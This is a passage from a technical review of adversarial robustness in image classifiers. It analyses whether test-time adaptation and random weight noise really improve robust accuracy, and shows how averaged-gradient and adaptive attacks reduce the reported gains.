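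Using these scaled directions, the paper measured how the loss on attacked images changes as the weights of an adversarially trained network move away from their trained values. The network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, was most accurate on attacked test images at epoch 103. Up to that point the loss changed little along a random direction, but in later epochs it changed more and more steeply. By the end the network classified 84% of attacked training images correctly but only 43% of attacked test images. Ten random directions gave very similar curves, as expected if the average curvature dominates in a network this size. So how much random noise raises the loss depends on when training stopped, and the increase seems to be larger in networks that overfit.

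### The attacked image belongs to the old weights

Those measurements used new attacks for every setting of the weights. Two earlier groups of researchers had kept the images attacked for the original weights, and according to *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* this severely underestimates the loss. The direction of the error is certain if the new attack finds the true maximum, because an old perturbation can never do more damage than the best new one:

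$$L(\theta+u,x+\delta_{\text{old}},y)\le\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta+u,x+\delta,y).$$

The inequality does not imply that every change to the weights weakens the old attack. The old perturbation was the best choice of pixels for the old weights, but those weights were not the worst possible ones for that perturbation. A random step may therefore raise or lower the loss on the old attacked image, and to first order the increases and decreases cancel on average. Random steps weaken the old attack on average only if the loss on that image curves downwards as the weights change.

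A toy loss shows how this can happen. Take one weight $w$, one pixel change $\delta$, and

$$L(w,\delta)=1+0.2w^2-0.5(\delta-w)^2.$$

The trained weight is $w=0$, so the best attack is $\delta=0$ and the loss is 1. Moving the weight by 0.1 in either direction lowers the loss on the old attack to 0.997, which looks like an improvement. But an attacker who recomputes the perturbation chooses $\delta=w$, which raises the loss to 1.002. Random movement looks helpful because the old attack was tuned to the old weight.

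Real attacks may be less finely tuned than this. PGD pushes many pixels to the limit of the budget. After a small change to the weights, the same limits may still be the best choice for most pixels, in which case the old attack remains nearly as strong as a new one.

### A lower loss does not mean a correct label

Accuracy depends only on whether the margin $m$ is above zero, whereas the loss also depends on how far $m$ is above or below zero. With two classes, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the prediction is correct when the loss is below $\log 2$, about 0.69.

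Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the barely misclassified image from the margin example, at $-0.05$, a 31% chance of the correct label. This raises expected accuracy, but the image's average loss also rises by about 0.001. The loss curve bends upwards, so a shift away from the correct label adds slightly more loss than an equal shift towards it removes. A directed step can have the opposite effect. If it moves an image from $-5$ to $-4$, the loss drops from 5.01 to 4.02, but the image is still misclassified, so accuracy does not change.

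The theorem of Sun and colleagues guarantees a correct label only if the loss starts close enough to $\log2$ for the guaranteed fall to bring it below that value. Because that fall can be very small, the guarantee would cover only images that are already almost on the decision boundary. These are also the images that random noise recovers most easily. Many recovered images far from the boundary would favour a directed effect, but the theorem doesn't predict how many to expect.

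### Must the best robust classifier adapt?

Huang et al. make the more ambitious claim in their abstract that adversarial training does not necessarily come close to the best possible performance on test inputs, because the Bayes-optimal robust estimator requires test-time adaptation. A Bayes-optimal estimator has the lowest average error, given the training data and prior beliefs about the problem. If the claim is right, a classifier with fixed weights falls short of the best possible performance however well it is trained.

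There is a natural way to understand why the test input might matter. Let $D$ be the training data. For an unattacked input, Bayesian prediction averages over all plausible weights:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x,D)\,d\theta.$$

The second factor can depend on $x$, because even an unlabelled image may be evidence about which weights are correct. But this dependence does not always affect the label. In the problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied, the data come from two equally likely Gaussian clouds centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If our beliefs about $\mu$ after training are also Gaussian, with mean $\hat\mu$ and equal uncertainty in every direction, then the Bayes-optimal label for an unattacked point is the sign of $\hat\mu^\top x$, which a linear classifier with fixed weights can compute. Whether the best classifier has to adapt therefore depends on the assumptions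 about the problem and the attacker.

Whether adaptation helps also depends on what the fixed classifier can compute. In an informal appendix, Sun and colleagues note that a small network whose weights vary with the input can draw decision boundaries that no single setting of its weights can, but that a large enough network could draw the same boundaries with fixed weights. They argue that adaptation is still worthwhile because learning in such a large class of networks would need far too much data.

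An artificial problem shows both the benefit and the danger of adapting to each input. Each input has two numbers, $x_1=\pm1$ and $x_2=\pm0.3$, with all four combinations equally likely. The correct label is the sign of $x_1x_2$. Suppose the classifier can only output the sign of $wx_1$, with one weight $w$. With any fixed $w$, it is right half the time. If it sets $w$ to the sign of $x_2$ for each input, it is always right. A larger model with fixed weights could do equally well by multiplying $x_1$ and $x_2$.

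An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.5 cannot flip the sign of $x_1$, so the fixed classifier still gets 50%. But the attacker can flip the sign of $x_2$, which makes the adaptive classifier choose the wrong weight every time, so its accuracy falls from 100% to zero under attack. If $x_2$ were $\pm1$ instead, the attacker could not flip its sign, and the adaptive classifier would stay at 100%.

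The theorem guarantees an improvement only on images where the two gradients agree, so an attacker who anticipates the update can again search for an image where they conflict. Training a network for its own update, as Huang's method does, encourages the gradients to agree on attacked training images, but no result here guarantees that they will still agree on a test image that the attacker chose to make them conflict.

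## Experiments on randomness alone

If random changes to the weights are enough to defeat an attack, a network that draws new random weights for every prediction should be robust without any adaptation. Several groups of researchers have built defences on this idea. Their networks learn nothing from the test image, so any gain in robust accuracy must come from the randomness itself or from training with it.

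### What secrecy can gain

An attacker facing random weights has to choose a perturbation before the defender draws them. Suppose a defender has two networks, and each has one perturbation that fools it but not the other. An attacker who knows which network will answer always succeeds. If the defender tosses a coin after the attack, the attacker succeeds half the time. In general,

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

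The left side is the highest average loss an attacker can cause without seeing the draw. The right side is the average loss when the attacker sees the weights first. The inequality holds because no perturbation can raise a network's loss more than the worst perturbation for that network. The gap between the two sides is the protection secrecy provides, and it is zero if one perturbation is the worst for every draw. A test-time update without random choices gets no such protection, because the attacker can compute it.

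To reach the left side, an attacker has to average gradients over many draws, as EoT does. An attacker who follows the gradient of a single draw may fall well short.

### Noise with a learned size

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, added Gaussian noise to the weights of every layer, in training as well as at test time:

$$\tilde w_i=w_i+\alpha\,\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_w^2).$$

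Here $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, and $\alpha$ is a coefficient the network learns for each layer, starting from 0.25. With $\alpha=0.1$, the noise is a tenth as large as the spread of the weights.

Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank every noise coefficient to below 0.01, and PGD then reduced accuracy to zero. After adversarial training, the coefficients ranged from 0.049 to 0.771 in the first five layers, and almost all the later ones were below 0.04. At 0.771, the noise in one layer was about three-quarters as large as the spread of that layer's weights, yet the network still classified 84.9% of clean images correctly.

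Rakin and colleagues also tested each trained network with the noise switched off, which is close to a direct test of the premise that random perturbation lowers clean accuracy. The table gives their percentages for five of the seven networks. The last column gives results for a network of the same shape after ordinary adversarial training.

| Network | Clean, noise off | Clean, noise on | PGD, noise off | PGD, noise on | PGD, ordinary adversarial training |
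|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 31.6 | 45.9 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-32 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 35.3 | 43.5 | 42.1 |
| ResNet-44 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 39.6 | 48.5 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-56 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 41.6 | 46.3 | 40.1 |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 88.1 | 87.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 | 46.1 |

Across all seven networks, the noise lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 to 1.3 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 4.7 to 14.3 points. The premise is therefore true here, but the loss in clean accuracy is small and easy to overlook.

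Comparing the networks with and without their noise exaggerates that gain. Without it, six of the seven did worse than an ordinary adversarially trained network, which suggests that they had come to depend on the noise. A network trained for its own test-time update might depend on that update in the same way. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the gain was between 1.4 and 7.7 points.

Adding noise outside the weights also raised ResNet-20's accuracy under PGD. It reached 43.3% with noise only on the input image and 43.8% with noise on the outputs of its layers. Weight noise did somewhat better at 45.9%, but most of the gain seems to come from having noise anywhere in the network.

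### Why more attack steps did not remove the gain

Rakin and colleagues anticipated the objection that noisy gradients had merely weakened the attack. They checked their defence for five warning signs of obfuscated gradients and found none. They also raised the number of PGD steps to 100. Accuracy stopped falling after about 40 steps and stayed above that of ordinary adversarial training. They argued that if noisy gradients were the explanation, enough steps should have broken the defence.

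A simple model of one pixel shows why that need not happen. Suppose the average gradient for the pixel is 0.1, and the noise in the weights adds a random error with standard deviation 1 at each step. A single draw gives the right sign only 54% of the time. With the usual steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, the pixel moves back and forth between its two limits. However many steps the attacker takes, the pixel's average position is only about a quarter of the way from its original value to the most damaging limit. If the attacker averages 25 draws before each step, the error shrinks to 0.2, the sign is right 69% of the time, and the average position is 80% of the way to that limit.

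Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of attack in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with the same noise method and attacked it using ten steps of PGD with five random restarts. At a budget of 4/255, the noise appeared to raise robust accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, 6.4 points below the network without noise.

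Popovic and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained image transformer, DeiT-S, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with noise in only one set of weights per block. The gain was smaller and again turned into a loss, this time with only five draws per step. Under averaged PGD, the noisy network was less robust than the same architecture without noise in all 16 combinations of network, budget and noise placement they tested. They did not repeat the CIFAR-10 experiments, so their results don't provide a corrected value for the 45.9%, but they make that figure hard to trust.

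Clean accuracy was higher with noise in all 16 combinations. For the ResNet-50 at 4/255, it was 82.0% with noise and 78.1% without. This is probably because the noise also weakened the attacks used during training. Adversarial training against weaker attacks usually lowers clean accuracy less and gives less robustness. The ResNet-50 without noise shows the same trade-off, with a clean accuracy of 82.9% at a training budget of 2/255. Clean accuracy can therefore rise while true robustness falls, and the rise here doesn't mean that random weights classify better.

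### Weights drawn from a learned distribution

*Adv-BNN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a less crude form of randomness than noise with a single size per layer. It gives every weight its own Gaussian distribution, with a learned mean $\mu_i$ and a learned standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Each pass through the network draws all the weights again, and the final prediction averages the class probabilities from 10 to 20 passes.

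Training on classification loss alone would tend to shrink the $\sigma_i$, as it shrank the coefficients of Rakin and colleagues. A Bayesian neural network counters this with a penalty on the distance between each weight's distribution and a fixed one, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $s_0$:

$$\log\frac{s_0}{\sigma_i}+\frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{2s_0^2}-\frac12.$$

For a given mean, the penalty is lowest at $\sigma_i=s_0$, so it keeps the weights random. Liu and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combination had a clean accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 80.3% for ordinary adversarial training. Under PGD with a budget of 0.035 (about 9/255), its robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 31.1% for ordinary adversarial training.

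Random weights without adversarial training gave no extra robustness. Liu and colleagues also measured how well attacks transfer between networks, by dividing the accuracy lost to a transferred attack by the accuracy lost to an attack on the target itself. Between an ordinary network and a random-weight network, neither adversarially trained, the ratio was about 0.85 in both directions, so attacks computed for fixed weights remained mostly effective against random ones. This fits the margin example, in which small noise almost never recovers images far on the wrong side of the boundary. PGD tends to push images of undefended networks a long way past it. Between defended networks the ratio was only 0.5 to 0.6, but these networks came from separate training runs, so their weights differed by far more than the noise.

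Liu and colleagues attacked their network using one new random draw per step. They expected the noise to cancel over many steps, and found little change even after 1,000. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over several draws before each step. He tested only STL-10 because of problems in the published code for the other datasets. At a budget of 0.035, accuracy fell from 37.6% to 30.3%, almost the same as the 30.6% he obtained from an ordinary adversarially trained network after tuning its settings.

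That comparison may slightly understate the benefit of random weights, because Zimmermann's tuned network classified only 53.9% of clean images correctly, while Adv-BNN classified 59.9%. Liu and colleagues' ordinary network had higher clean accuracy, 63.2%, and lower robust accuracy, 27.4%. Adv-BNN lies between these two networks on both measures, so it could still have a small advantage at this budget, though far less than the original ten points. When Zimmermann also used averaged gradients in training, Adv-BNN reached 31.2%, and he considered the difference from the ordinary network too small to be meaningful.

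The table collects the results with averaged gradients, as percentages of attacked images classified correctly.

| Network and budget | Fixed weights | Random weights, one draw per step | Random weights, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 44.5 |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3 | 44.8 | 40.6 |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2 | 31.1 | 25.9 |
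| Adv-BNN on STL-10, 0.035 | 30.6 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Adv-BNN on STL-10, 0.07 | 10.8 | 21.1 | 8.6 |

The third column shows that random weights alone can produce gains of 2.5 to 10 points under an attack that handles the randomness badly. Published gains from test-time adaptation are often no larger, so randomness could explain them too. But in these experiments the attacker always worked on the random network itself, so the results don't show how much a small random change to the weights would gain under a transfer attack from the static model.

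### How much noise an unprepared network tolerates

Rakin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained their networks with noise. A network trained without it may tolerate much less. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) injected noise at test time into a network called ParamNet, presumably into its parameters. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduced the network to random guessing. Training with noise restored its clean accuracy. Raising the standard deviation to 0.07 then made the network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy somewhat.

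This result supports the premise less strongly than it appears to, because a standard deviation of 0.02 can be large or small depending on the layer. If the noise was in the weights, we can compare it with a common initialisation scheme, which gives a layer's weights a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each unit. In a first layer with 3×3 filters on three colour channels, $n=27$ and the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.27, so the noise would be about 7% as large. In a later layer, also with 3×3 filters but with 512 input channels, $n=4608$ and the standard deviation is 0.021. The noise there would be about as large as the weights, so the network's failure is unsurprising.

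An adaptation update is probably much smaller. Sun and colleagues took ten steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If each gradient had length 10, the whole update would have length at most 0.1. Random noise of that length, spread over a million weights, has a standard deviation of only 0.0001 per weight, which is 200 times smaller than 0.02. The gradient length is a guess, and real updates may concentrate in a few layers, but we can learn little about displacements of this size from noise that destroys a network. A better test would measure the update, add random noise of the same size, and check whether clean accuracy falls.

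### Matched random perturbation, step by step

Such an experiment needs only the trained model, the adaptation method and the test images.

1. Adapt the model to a test image and record the change in each layer, $\Delta_l=\theta'_l-\theta_l$. Do this separately for the clean and the attacked version, since the updates may differ in size.
2. For each layer, draw a vector $g_l$ of independent standard normal numbers, one per weight, and rescale it to the length of the update:

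$$u_l=\|\Delta_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}.$$

3. Classify the image with the weights $\theta+u$, then restore $\theta$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many random seeds and average the resulting accuracies.
5. Compare the static, randomly perturbed and adapted models on clean images, on one fixed set of images from a transfer attack, and under adaptive attacks.

If the method also re-estimates the averages in the normalisation layers, noise has to be added to those averages too. The predictions from the draws in step 4 should not be combined by vote, because voting across random networks is itself a defence, much like averaging predictions in Adv-BNN.

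Random noise could do better than adaptation under the adaptive attacks in step 5 merely because the attacker cannot know the noise in advance, whereas an update without random choices is predictable. Evaluators can check this by attacking the perturbed model twice, once with EoT over many seeds and once with a single seed that the attacker knows. Only the second attack makes the comparison fair, because the attacker can then predict the noise as well as the update.

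Detecting small differences also takes many images. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacked images, only the adapted model is right on 25 and only the perturbed model is right on 15. Adaptation is then ahead by one percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the lead could easily be chance. With the same proportions in 10,000 images, the standard error is only 0.2 points. Running more random seeds gives a more precise average for the perturbed model, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing on too few images.

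Random noise changes the outputs of a large network very little, so it makes sense to repeat the experiment with noise at 3, 10, 30 and 100 times the matched size. If robust accuracy under the transfer attack does not rise at any of these sizes, random displacement is a poor explanation for the gain. If it rises at ten times the matched size while clean accuracy holds, changing the outputs may be enough to produce the gain, even though moving the weights by the matched distance is not.

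Comparing the update with noise is also biased against the noise if the network was trained with the update, as Huang's was, but never with the noise. The experiments of Rakin and colleagues suggest that training with noise makes a large difference. A fairer comparison would train a second network in the same way, with matched noise in place of the self-supervised step.

### Adapting on a different image

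Unlike an adaptation update, random noise depends on neither the image nor the self-supervised task. A second control can separate these two differences by adapting the model to image B and then using the adapted weights to classify image A.

| Change to the weights | Same size in each layer | Direction comes from the self-supervised task | Direction comes from the image to classify |
|---|---|---|---|
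| Matched random perturbation | Yes | No | No |
| Adaptation to a different image, rescaled | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adaptation to the image itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This control takes little compute. After adapting the model once to each of 1,000 images, evaluators can shuffle the updates among the images, rescale each update to the right length in every layer, and classify again. For methods that adapt to a whole batch, they can shuffle the updates among batches instead.

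If an update from the wrong image helps as much as one from the right image, the gain does not depend on fitting the weights to the particular input. The update could still improve generalisation more broadly, because attacked images may share some property that it corrects. The online method of Sun and colleagues benefited in a similar way from thousands of images with the same kind of noise. Evaluators could test this by taking the wrong image once from the clean images and once from the attacked ones. If only updates from attacked images help, the network is probably compensating for something those images have in common. If both kinds help equally, it becomes more likely that the gain comes from moving the weights in directions to which the outputs are sensitive.

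Swapping updates between images has no power as a control when the updates are nearly the same for every image, because the swap then changes almost nothing. Evaluators should therefore also report the average cosine similarity between the updates of different images.

### Fixing the seed of a randomised defence

Many adaptive defences make random choices, for instance when they crop or flip the test image. Croce and colleagues sometimes fixed the random seed to see whether a defence's effect came mainly from its optimisation or from its randomness. They did this with a defence by Mao and colleagues, which changes the image and leaves the classifier's weights alone.

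The defence takes 40 gradient steps on the pixels to lower a contrastive loss. This loss is low when altered copies of the same image have similar representations and copies of different images do not. Because the alterations are random, the defence can turn the same attacked image into a slightly different image each time it runs.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Static model, attacked directly | 59.4% |
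| Full defence, transfer attack from the static model | 63.9% |
| Full defence, BPDA with gradients averaged over 16 runs | 58.4% |
| Full defence with a fixed seed, BPDA without averaging | 56.4% |

Fixing the seed made the defence's choices predictable, so the attacker could plan for them. Accuracy fell by another two points, from 58.4% to 56.4%, so randomness had contributed roughly that much. Some of the difference may have been real protection, because the attacker couldn't predict random choices, and some may have arisen because the attack averaged over too few runs. Repeating the attack on the randomised defence with several hundred runs per step would help to tell these apart. If accuracy then approached 56.4%, most of the two points would have come from the weakness of the original attack. The single fixed seed could also have been an unlucky one for the defence.

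The defence scored one point below the static model even with its randomness. Without the randomness, the optimisation lowered the model's accuracy by three points. The 4.5-point gain under the transfer attack therefore depended on the attacker ignoring the defence.

Fixing the seed removes the attacker's uncertainty, but the 40 gradient steps still move the image in the direction that lowers the contrastive loss. The test therefore separates the effect of hiding the seed from the effect of optimisation. It does not show whether a random shift of the same size would have produced the same 63.9% under the transfer attack. Testing that would require replacing the gradient steps with a random change to the pixels.

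Another detail suggests that the gain did not come only from the image being classified. The released code takes the "different images" for the contrastive loss from the same batch, so they too were attacked. Croce and colleagues wrote their own version, which took these images from a separate set that the attacker could not see, and the defence no longer improved on the static model even under a transfer attack. They also had to reduce the batch from 512 images to 50, which may have weakened the defence, although their transfer results closely matched the published ones.

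### Retraining with fresh randomness

A small displacement of the weights hides little from an attacker if one perturbation works against nearly all the possible weights. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, tested the opposite extreme, in which the defender trains a new network from scratch only after the attacker has submitted a set of attacked images. The defender uses adversarial training with new random numbers, which determine such things as the initial weights and the starting points of the attacks used in training. The attacker knows everything about the procedure except these numbers.

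To attack this defence, Chen and colleagues trained ten networks of their own with independent randomness and looked for perturbations that worked against all of them. They used two versions of their Greedy Model Space Attack. One raises the average loss over the networks, and the other raises the lowest loss. They then trained another network and measured its accuracy on the perturbed images. They also tried transfer attacks from a single static model, and an attack that repeatedly retrains the network and attacks only the latest version.

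| Network and attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Static model, AutoAttack | 45.3% | 86.6% |
| Retrained, AutoAttack from the static model | 72.1% | 96.1% |
| Retrained, PGD from the static model | 59.1% | 96.5% |
| Retrained, attack on the latest network | 58.6% | 95.5% |
| Retrained, attack on the lowest loss over the networks | 57.8% | 95.5% |
| Retrained, attack on the average loss over the networks | 54.1% | 94.3% |

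Even under the strongest attack, retraining left accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost nine points above that of the static model. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 87.7% to 88.5%. The comparison under attack slightly favours retraining, because the static model's 45.3% was measured with AutoAttack, which is usually stronger than the PGD that Chen and colleagues used for their own attacks. The static model would probably have scored somewhat higher under PGD, making the gain smaller.

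The evidence here points to hidden randomness, rather than fitting to the test inputs, as the explanation for the result. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues write of retraining "on a new batch of test-time data", but their account of the experiment mentions only fresh randomness. Adversarial training also needs labels, which the test images do not have. If the test images were not used in training, the new weights cannot suit them any better than the old ones did. An attacker who obtained the new weights would presumably bring accuracy back down to about 45%, because the new network had the same kind of training as the old one.

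Another defence in the same paper suggests that fitting to the test images matters even less. It also trains a new network for each set of test images, but it uses those images, without labels, to train the network to represent them in the same way as the training images. It has no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it scored 66.6% on attacks that AutoAttack generated against a static model, but only 5.5% under the attack on the average loss. Combining new randomness with fitting to the test images was therefore not enough to make the defence robust. Liu and colleagues had likewise found that random weights without adversarial training gave no robustness.

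Retraining seems to work because independently trained robust networks have partly different weaknesses. Rakin and colleagues saw signs of this when they exchanged PGD attacks between two adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, one with noise and one without. Each network correctly classified about 75% of the images made to attack the other. In the CIFAR-10 results, PGD from one static model did about 68% of the damage of a direct attack, and the attack on the average loss did about 80%. We calculated these figures with the transfer ratio of Liu and colleagues, taking 45.3% as the accuracy under a direct attack.

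Attacking the average loss over ten networks amounts to EoT with ten draws. Popovic and colleagues could use 25 draws at every step because each draw of the weights required only one more gradient, whereas here each draw requires a full training run. Attacking more networks might therefore reduce the 54.1% further, by an unknown amount. The defender also needs a lot of computation, since the CIFAR-10 procedure takes 110 epochs of adversarial training for every set of test images.

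This is the clearest case in which changing the weights independently of the test input raises robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. It contradicts the premise that random changes must harm clean accuracy, but only because training guides the random changes towards weights that classify well. A gradient step on one image moves the weights much less than retraining does, and an attacker who has the model can usually compute the resulting weights.

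## Attacks that take the adaptation into account

An attacker who can compute the adapted weights can optimise the image against them. Some defenders have still expected an advantage, because the model changes after the attacker has chosen the image.

### Who moves last

With a static model, the defender chooses the weights first and the attacker then chooses the perturbation. The lowest loss the defender can guarantee is called the minimax value. If the defender could choose the best weights after seeing the attack, the loss would be the maximin value, which is never higher:

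$$\max_\delta\min_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;\min_\theta\max_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Chen, Guo and colleagues use this inequality in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) to argue that moving last cannot hurt the defender. They add that a defender can always do at least as well as a static model by picking an update rule that ignores the test images.

The maximin value is too optimistic, though, because the minimum over $\theta$ depends on the true label $y$. Suppose images have a single pixel, with value 0.4 for cats and 0.6 for dogs. An attacker who can change the pixel by 0.1 can turn both into 0.5. For each attacked image, some setting of the weights gives the right label, so the maximin error is zero. But a defender who sees 0.5 cannot tell which setting that is, and any fixed rule for choosing one will be wrong for either cats or dogs.

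In practice the defender commits to an update rule $\Gamma$ in advance, and we have to assume that the attacker knows it:

$$\min_\Gamma\max_\delta L\big(\Gamma(x+\delta),\,x+\delta,\,y\big).$$

This is again a minimax problem. If $\Gamma$ makes no random choices and uses only the image it has to classify, a flexible enough static model could do equally well.

Hidden randomness can give the defender an advantage, as the experiments with retrained networks suggested, and so can a batch of test images. Chen and colleagues prove that for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1/3 there are two-class problems in which every static classifier has an error of at least $(1-\epsilon)/2$, while an adaptive one can keep its error to at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, that is at least 45% against at most 10%. Their definition of each problem includes the number of test inputs, and the advantage presumably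 comes from having several. A large unlabelled batch might show which features an attacker cannot disturb when the training set is too small to show it. The theorem shows only that such problems exist, so we can't tell from it whether image classification is one of them.

For a single gradient step, $\theta'=\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta\ell_s(\theta,x+\delta)$, the chain rule gives the gradient that an adaptive attack needs:

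$$\nabla_\delta\,L(\theta',x+\delta,y)=\nabla_xL(\theta',x+\delta,y)-\eta\,\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\ell_s(\theta,x+\delta)\big]\,\nabla_{\theta}L(\theta',x+\delta,y).$$

The first term treats the new weights as fixed, and the second accounts for how changing the pixels would change those weights. An attacker can drop the second term, which is proportional to $\eta$, and recompute $\theta'$ before each step. A transfer attack is even cruder because it uses the old weights $\theta$ throughout.

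### Dent and its gain of over 20 points

*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) proposed a defence called Dent, short for defensive entropy. Like TENT, it makes the network's predictions more confident by lowering their entropy. It works on any trained classifier with batch normalisation layers, and changes only those layers. Gradient steps update their scale and shift values, and Dent can also re-estimate their averages and variances from the test batch. Dent can also blur the image, adjusting the amount of blur to lower the same entropy. It resets all changes after each batch of 128 images.

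The basic version of Dent shares one set of scale and shift values across the batch and takes 30 steps. A stronger version, Dent+, gives each image its own values and takes six steps. Wang and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, using other groups' published adversarially trained networks. On a network by Carmon and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.5% to 74.7% with Dent and 82.3% with Dent+. Dent+ also raised accuracy from 43.2% to 71.8% on a network by Wong and colleagues, and from 41.4% to 64.4% on one by Ding and colleagues.

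The gain grew with the number of steps. Ding's network reached 46.5% accuracy after one step of Dent+, 57.7% after three and 64.4% after six. More steps move the weights further, so the result fits both the perturbation and the generalisation explanations. It would also fit if the extra steps made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find.

Wang and colleagues credit the gain to a "last move advantage". Each time the attacker updates the image, Dent updates the model, so the attacker always works from an out-of-date gradient. They also say that the update is deterministic given the input, the model and any earlier updates. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore run Dent privately as often as needed and predict the defender's last update before submitting anything.

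### What the batch contributes

For two classes, a small entropy step on one image alone can only strengthen the existing prediction. Dent+ gives each image its own parameters, so it may seem to have no way of correcting a mistake. But its loss has a second part that keeps predictions spread across the classes. Write $p_{ic}$ for the probability that image $i$ gets for class $c$, and $S_c=\sum_ip_{ic}$ for the batch total. The loss is

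$$-\sum_{i,c}p_{ic}\log p_{ic}+\sum_cS_c\log S_c.$$

Its derivative with respect to $p_{ic}$ is $\log(S_c/p_{ic})$. Consider an image whose probability is split between classes $a$ and $b$. A small step lowers the probability of $a$ exactly when

$$\frac{S_a}{S_b}>\frac{p_{ia}}{p_{ib}}.$$

Suppose the network gives an attacked image of a cat 52% for dog and 48% for cat, and the batch totals are 16 for dog and 12 for cat. The image's dog-to-cat ratio is 1.08, below the batch's 1.33, so the update moves the prediction towards cat. If the attack had pushed the image to 95% dog and 5% cat, its ratio would be 19, well above the batch's, and the update would make the network even more certain of the wrong answer.

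So Dent+ can recover barely misclassified images by assuming that test batches contain similar numbers of each class. It can do this without random noise and without learning anything about cats from the image itself. When the assumption is true, it provides real information, and one could call using it a modest form of better generalisation.

Adaptation also gives an attacker a new target. Chen and colleagues distinguish batches that arrive in their natural order from batches that the attacker assembles after collecting many test images. They report that they could "completely break" Dent in the second setting. An attacker could do this by exploiting the loss. In a batch made up almost entirely of dogs, the total for dog might be 20 times the total for cat. The update would then push every dog away from the correct label unless the network already favoured dog over cat by at least 20 to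 1.

### Dent's own adaptive attacks and ablations

Wang and colleagues tried two attacks of their own. The first, "denying updates", runs AutoAttack to completion on the static model and then feeds the resulting adversarial examples to Dent, which makes it a transfer attack. The table compares accuracy under this attack with accuracy under two direct attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary training, budget 1.5/255 | Adversarial training, budget 8/255 |
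|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the static model | 11.6% | 42.0% |
| The same images, given to Dent | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| AutoAttack on Dent itself | 21.2% | 50.4% |

The second attack mixes attacked and clean images in one batch, with as few as one attacked image to 15 clean ones. Dent still beat adversarial training alone within ten steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that confident clean images contribute little to the update, so the attacked image determines it. Neither attack searches for pixels that would spoil the update.

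Their ablations compare the parts of the update on an adversarially trained network. Without any update, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.8%. Re-estimating only the averages and variances lowered this to 41.8%, updating only the scale and shift values raised it to 49.9%, and doing both gave 50.4%. If any change to the normalisation layers were enough to defeat the attack, re-estimating the averages and variances should have helped too. However, AutoAttack ran on the adapted network and could adjust to that change, so the result is only weak evidence about transfer attacks from the static model.

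Dent raised the ImageNet accuracy of a network trained by Wong and colleagues by more than 20 points on clean images and by more than 14 points under a 30-step PGD attack. Random parameter perturbation is a very poor explanation for such a rise on clean images, but correcting a mismatch in the normalisation averages could explain it.

### How a weak transfer attack inflates a gain

A defence built on a neural ODE shows how much the transferred images matter. A neural ODE layer computes its output by following a differential equation from the features it receives. The designers trained this equation to have stable resting points, so that small changes to the features would fade. They placed the layer on top of an adversarially trained network and reported 57.8% robust accuracy.

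Croce and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 images. The static network scored 53.9% under AutoAttack. When they gave the resulting images to the network with the ODE layer, it scored 60.9%, an apparent gain of seven points. They then attacked the static network with APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack includes, and gave those images to the network with the ODE layer. Its score fell to 52.2%, below the static network's 53.9%.

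We can write the number of images that the defended model gets right as

$$539-\text{lost}+\text{recovered}.$$

The static network classified 539 of the 1,000 images correctly. The defence raised this by 70, which is the number it recovered from the other 461 minus any it lost from the 539. It probably lost very few, because AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so the 539 were unperturbed. AutoAttack also stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it, so many of the 461 may have been only just across the decision boundary.

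APGD kept raising the loss for 100 steps, even after the network misclassified an image. The attacked versions of the 539 images were therefore close to the boundary, and many of the rest were far beyond it. This time the defence caused a net loss of 17 correct classifications. Transferred AutoAttack, by contrast, leaves many images with margins just below zero and hardly any just above it. The earlier margin calculation showed that even random noise raises accuracy in that situation.

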